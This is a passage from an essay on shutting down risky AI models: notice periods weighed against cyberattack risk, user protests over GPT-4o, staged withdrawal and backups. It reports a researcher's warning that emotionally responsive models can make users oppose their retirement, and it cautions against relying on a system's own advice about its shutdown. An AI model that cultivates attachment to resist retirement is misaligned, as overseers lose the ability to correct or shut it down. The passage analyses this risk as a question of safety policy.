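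Users still can't tell what would lead to another withdrawal. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration hadn't published its framework for advanced models, so the public didn't know which models it covered.

### How much notice is worth the risk?

Suppose 10 million people use an assistant that its provider has decided to shut down for safety reasons. If the provider gives no notice, each user loses 5 hours to missed appointments, lost files and learning a new system. With 60 days' notice, each loses only 2 hours, which saves 30 million hours in total.

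During those 60 days, however, the assistant might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. An attack that took 100 hours from each of 60 million people would waste 6 billion hours. A 0.5% chance of such an attack would mean an expected loss of 30 million hours, the same amount that notice saves. If the chance were higher, it would be better to close the assistant at once.

A shorter notice period might be better than either. Suppose the chance of the attack is 1%, spread evenly over the 60 days, and a week's notice would save 18 million of the 30 million hours because most people move their files in the first few days.

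| Notice | Hours of disruption avoided | Expected hours lost to an attack | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 18 million | 7 million | 11 million saved |
| 60 days | 30 million | 60 million | 30 million lost |

The risk may not be spread evenly, since attackers can learn from an announcement how long they have left. The calculation also leaves out the value of using the assistant during the notice period. That value would be just as great on the 61st day, so it matters for deciding whether to close the assistant at all, rather than how much notice to give.

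Adding up hours becomes harder to defend when people might die. Forty years is about 350,000 hours, so 10 million users losing three hours each lose as much time in total as about 86 people who each die 40 years early. Few of us would let 86 people die to save those users three hours each. We accept some deaths for convenience, for instance by letting cars go faster than 20 miles an hour, but that doesn't mean small inconveniences outweigh a death whenever there are enough of them.

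Some users may also lose far more than the average of five hours. If 10,000 of them are like Samir and lose 1,000 hours each, they account for 10 million of the 50 million hours lost in a shutdown without notice, and everybody else loses about four hours. The provider could help those 10,000 people by phoning them or their carers and setting up a replacement, without keeping a dangerous system open to everyone for 60 days.

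How much notice is safe depends on why the system has to close. If Sacks was right about Fable 5, 60 days' notice would have given attackers two more months with a dangerous tool. If Anthropic was right, waiting would have added almost no danger, and even a small disruption was hard to justify. Delay may be safer when a system is unlawful, for example if a court finds that a developer trained a model on stolen medical records. Keeping the model running for two months would prolong the wrong, but the developer could compensate the patients, whereas nobody could undo a fatal attack. If the system mainly harms its own users, withdrawing it gradually may harm them least.

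### When users defend an unsafe model

Users may also campaign to keep a system that ought to close. Keeman and Keeman report one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally responsive can influence its users so strongly that they oppose its retirement. The researcher considered the attachment itself a safety problem. A company could produce this effect unintentionally by training a model to give replies that people like.

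The protests over GPT-4o show that users' campaigns to keep a model available can work, at least for a while. Most of the protesters couldn't have known that the model was more likely than a later one to miss a crisis. A user who turned to GPT-4o for comfort every night for a year never saw the conversation in which it failed to notice that a teenager was in danger. Her experience is good evidence of what she would lose but poor evidence of how safe the model is for other people.

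Whoever decides whether to shut a system down should ask users what they would lose, but shouldn't treat a large protest as evidence that the system is safe. They also shouldn't dismiss every objection as a symptom of attachment, since users may be right that officials have exaggerated the danger.

The Irish Times columnist also pointed out that someone who began to worry about AI's hold on humanity would probably ask a search engine or a chatbot whether to use the kill switch. People shouldn't rely only on a system's own advice about whether to shut it down.

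### Preparing before launch

A developer can do a lot before launch to make an urgent shutdown less harmful. According to cloudmagazin (2026), teams whose software worked with more than one model were able to switch to another in June 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a partner that kept one as a backup for the other would have lost both. A backup from a different company also protects against an order that covers all of one company's models.

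Samir's backup could be much simpler. If the app also kept his appointments in his phone's ordinary calendar, the alarms would still go off after the model stopped.

A developer can also withdraw the dangerous part of a system first. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The system notifies users when it blocks a request and sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, which is annoying but much less disruptive than losing the whole model. If filtering isn't enough, the developer could stop accepting new customers, then close the accounts of people who can easily switch, and close the most dependent users' accounts last.

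That order would be wrong for a companion chatbot that encouraged lonely people to harm themselves, because its most dependent users would be in the most danger. They would need to lose access first, with somebody ready to talk to them when it happened.

Organisations can limit how much they depend on a new model. A hospital could run it alongside the old system for several months and occasionally switch the new model off for an afternoon to check that staff can cope, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. Limiting Samir's dependence is harder to justify, because a rule that kept him from relying on the app would deprive him of the same help as a shutdown. The developer could instead ask him and his daughter to try the backup for a week before he starts using the app, to see whether he can manage with the backup.
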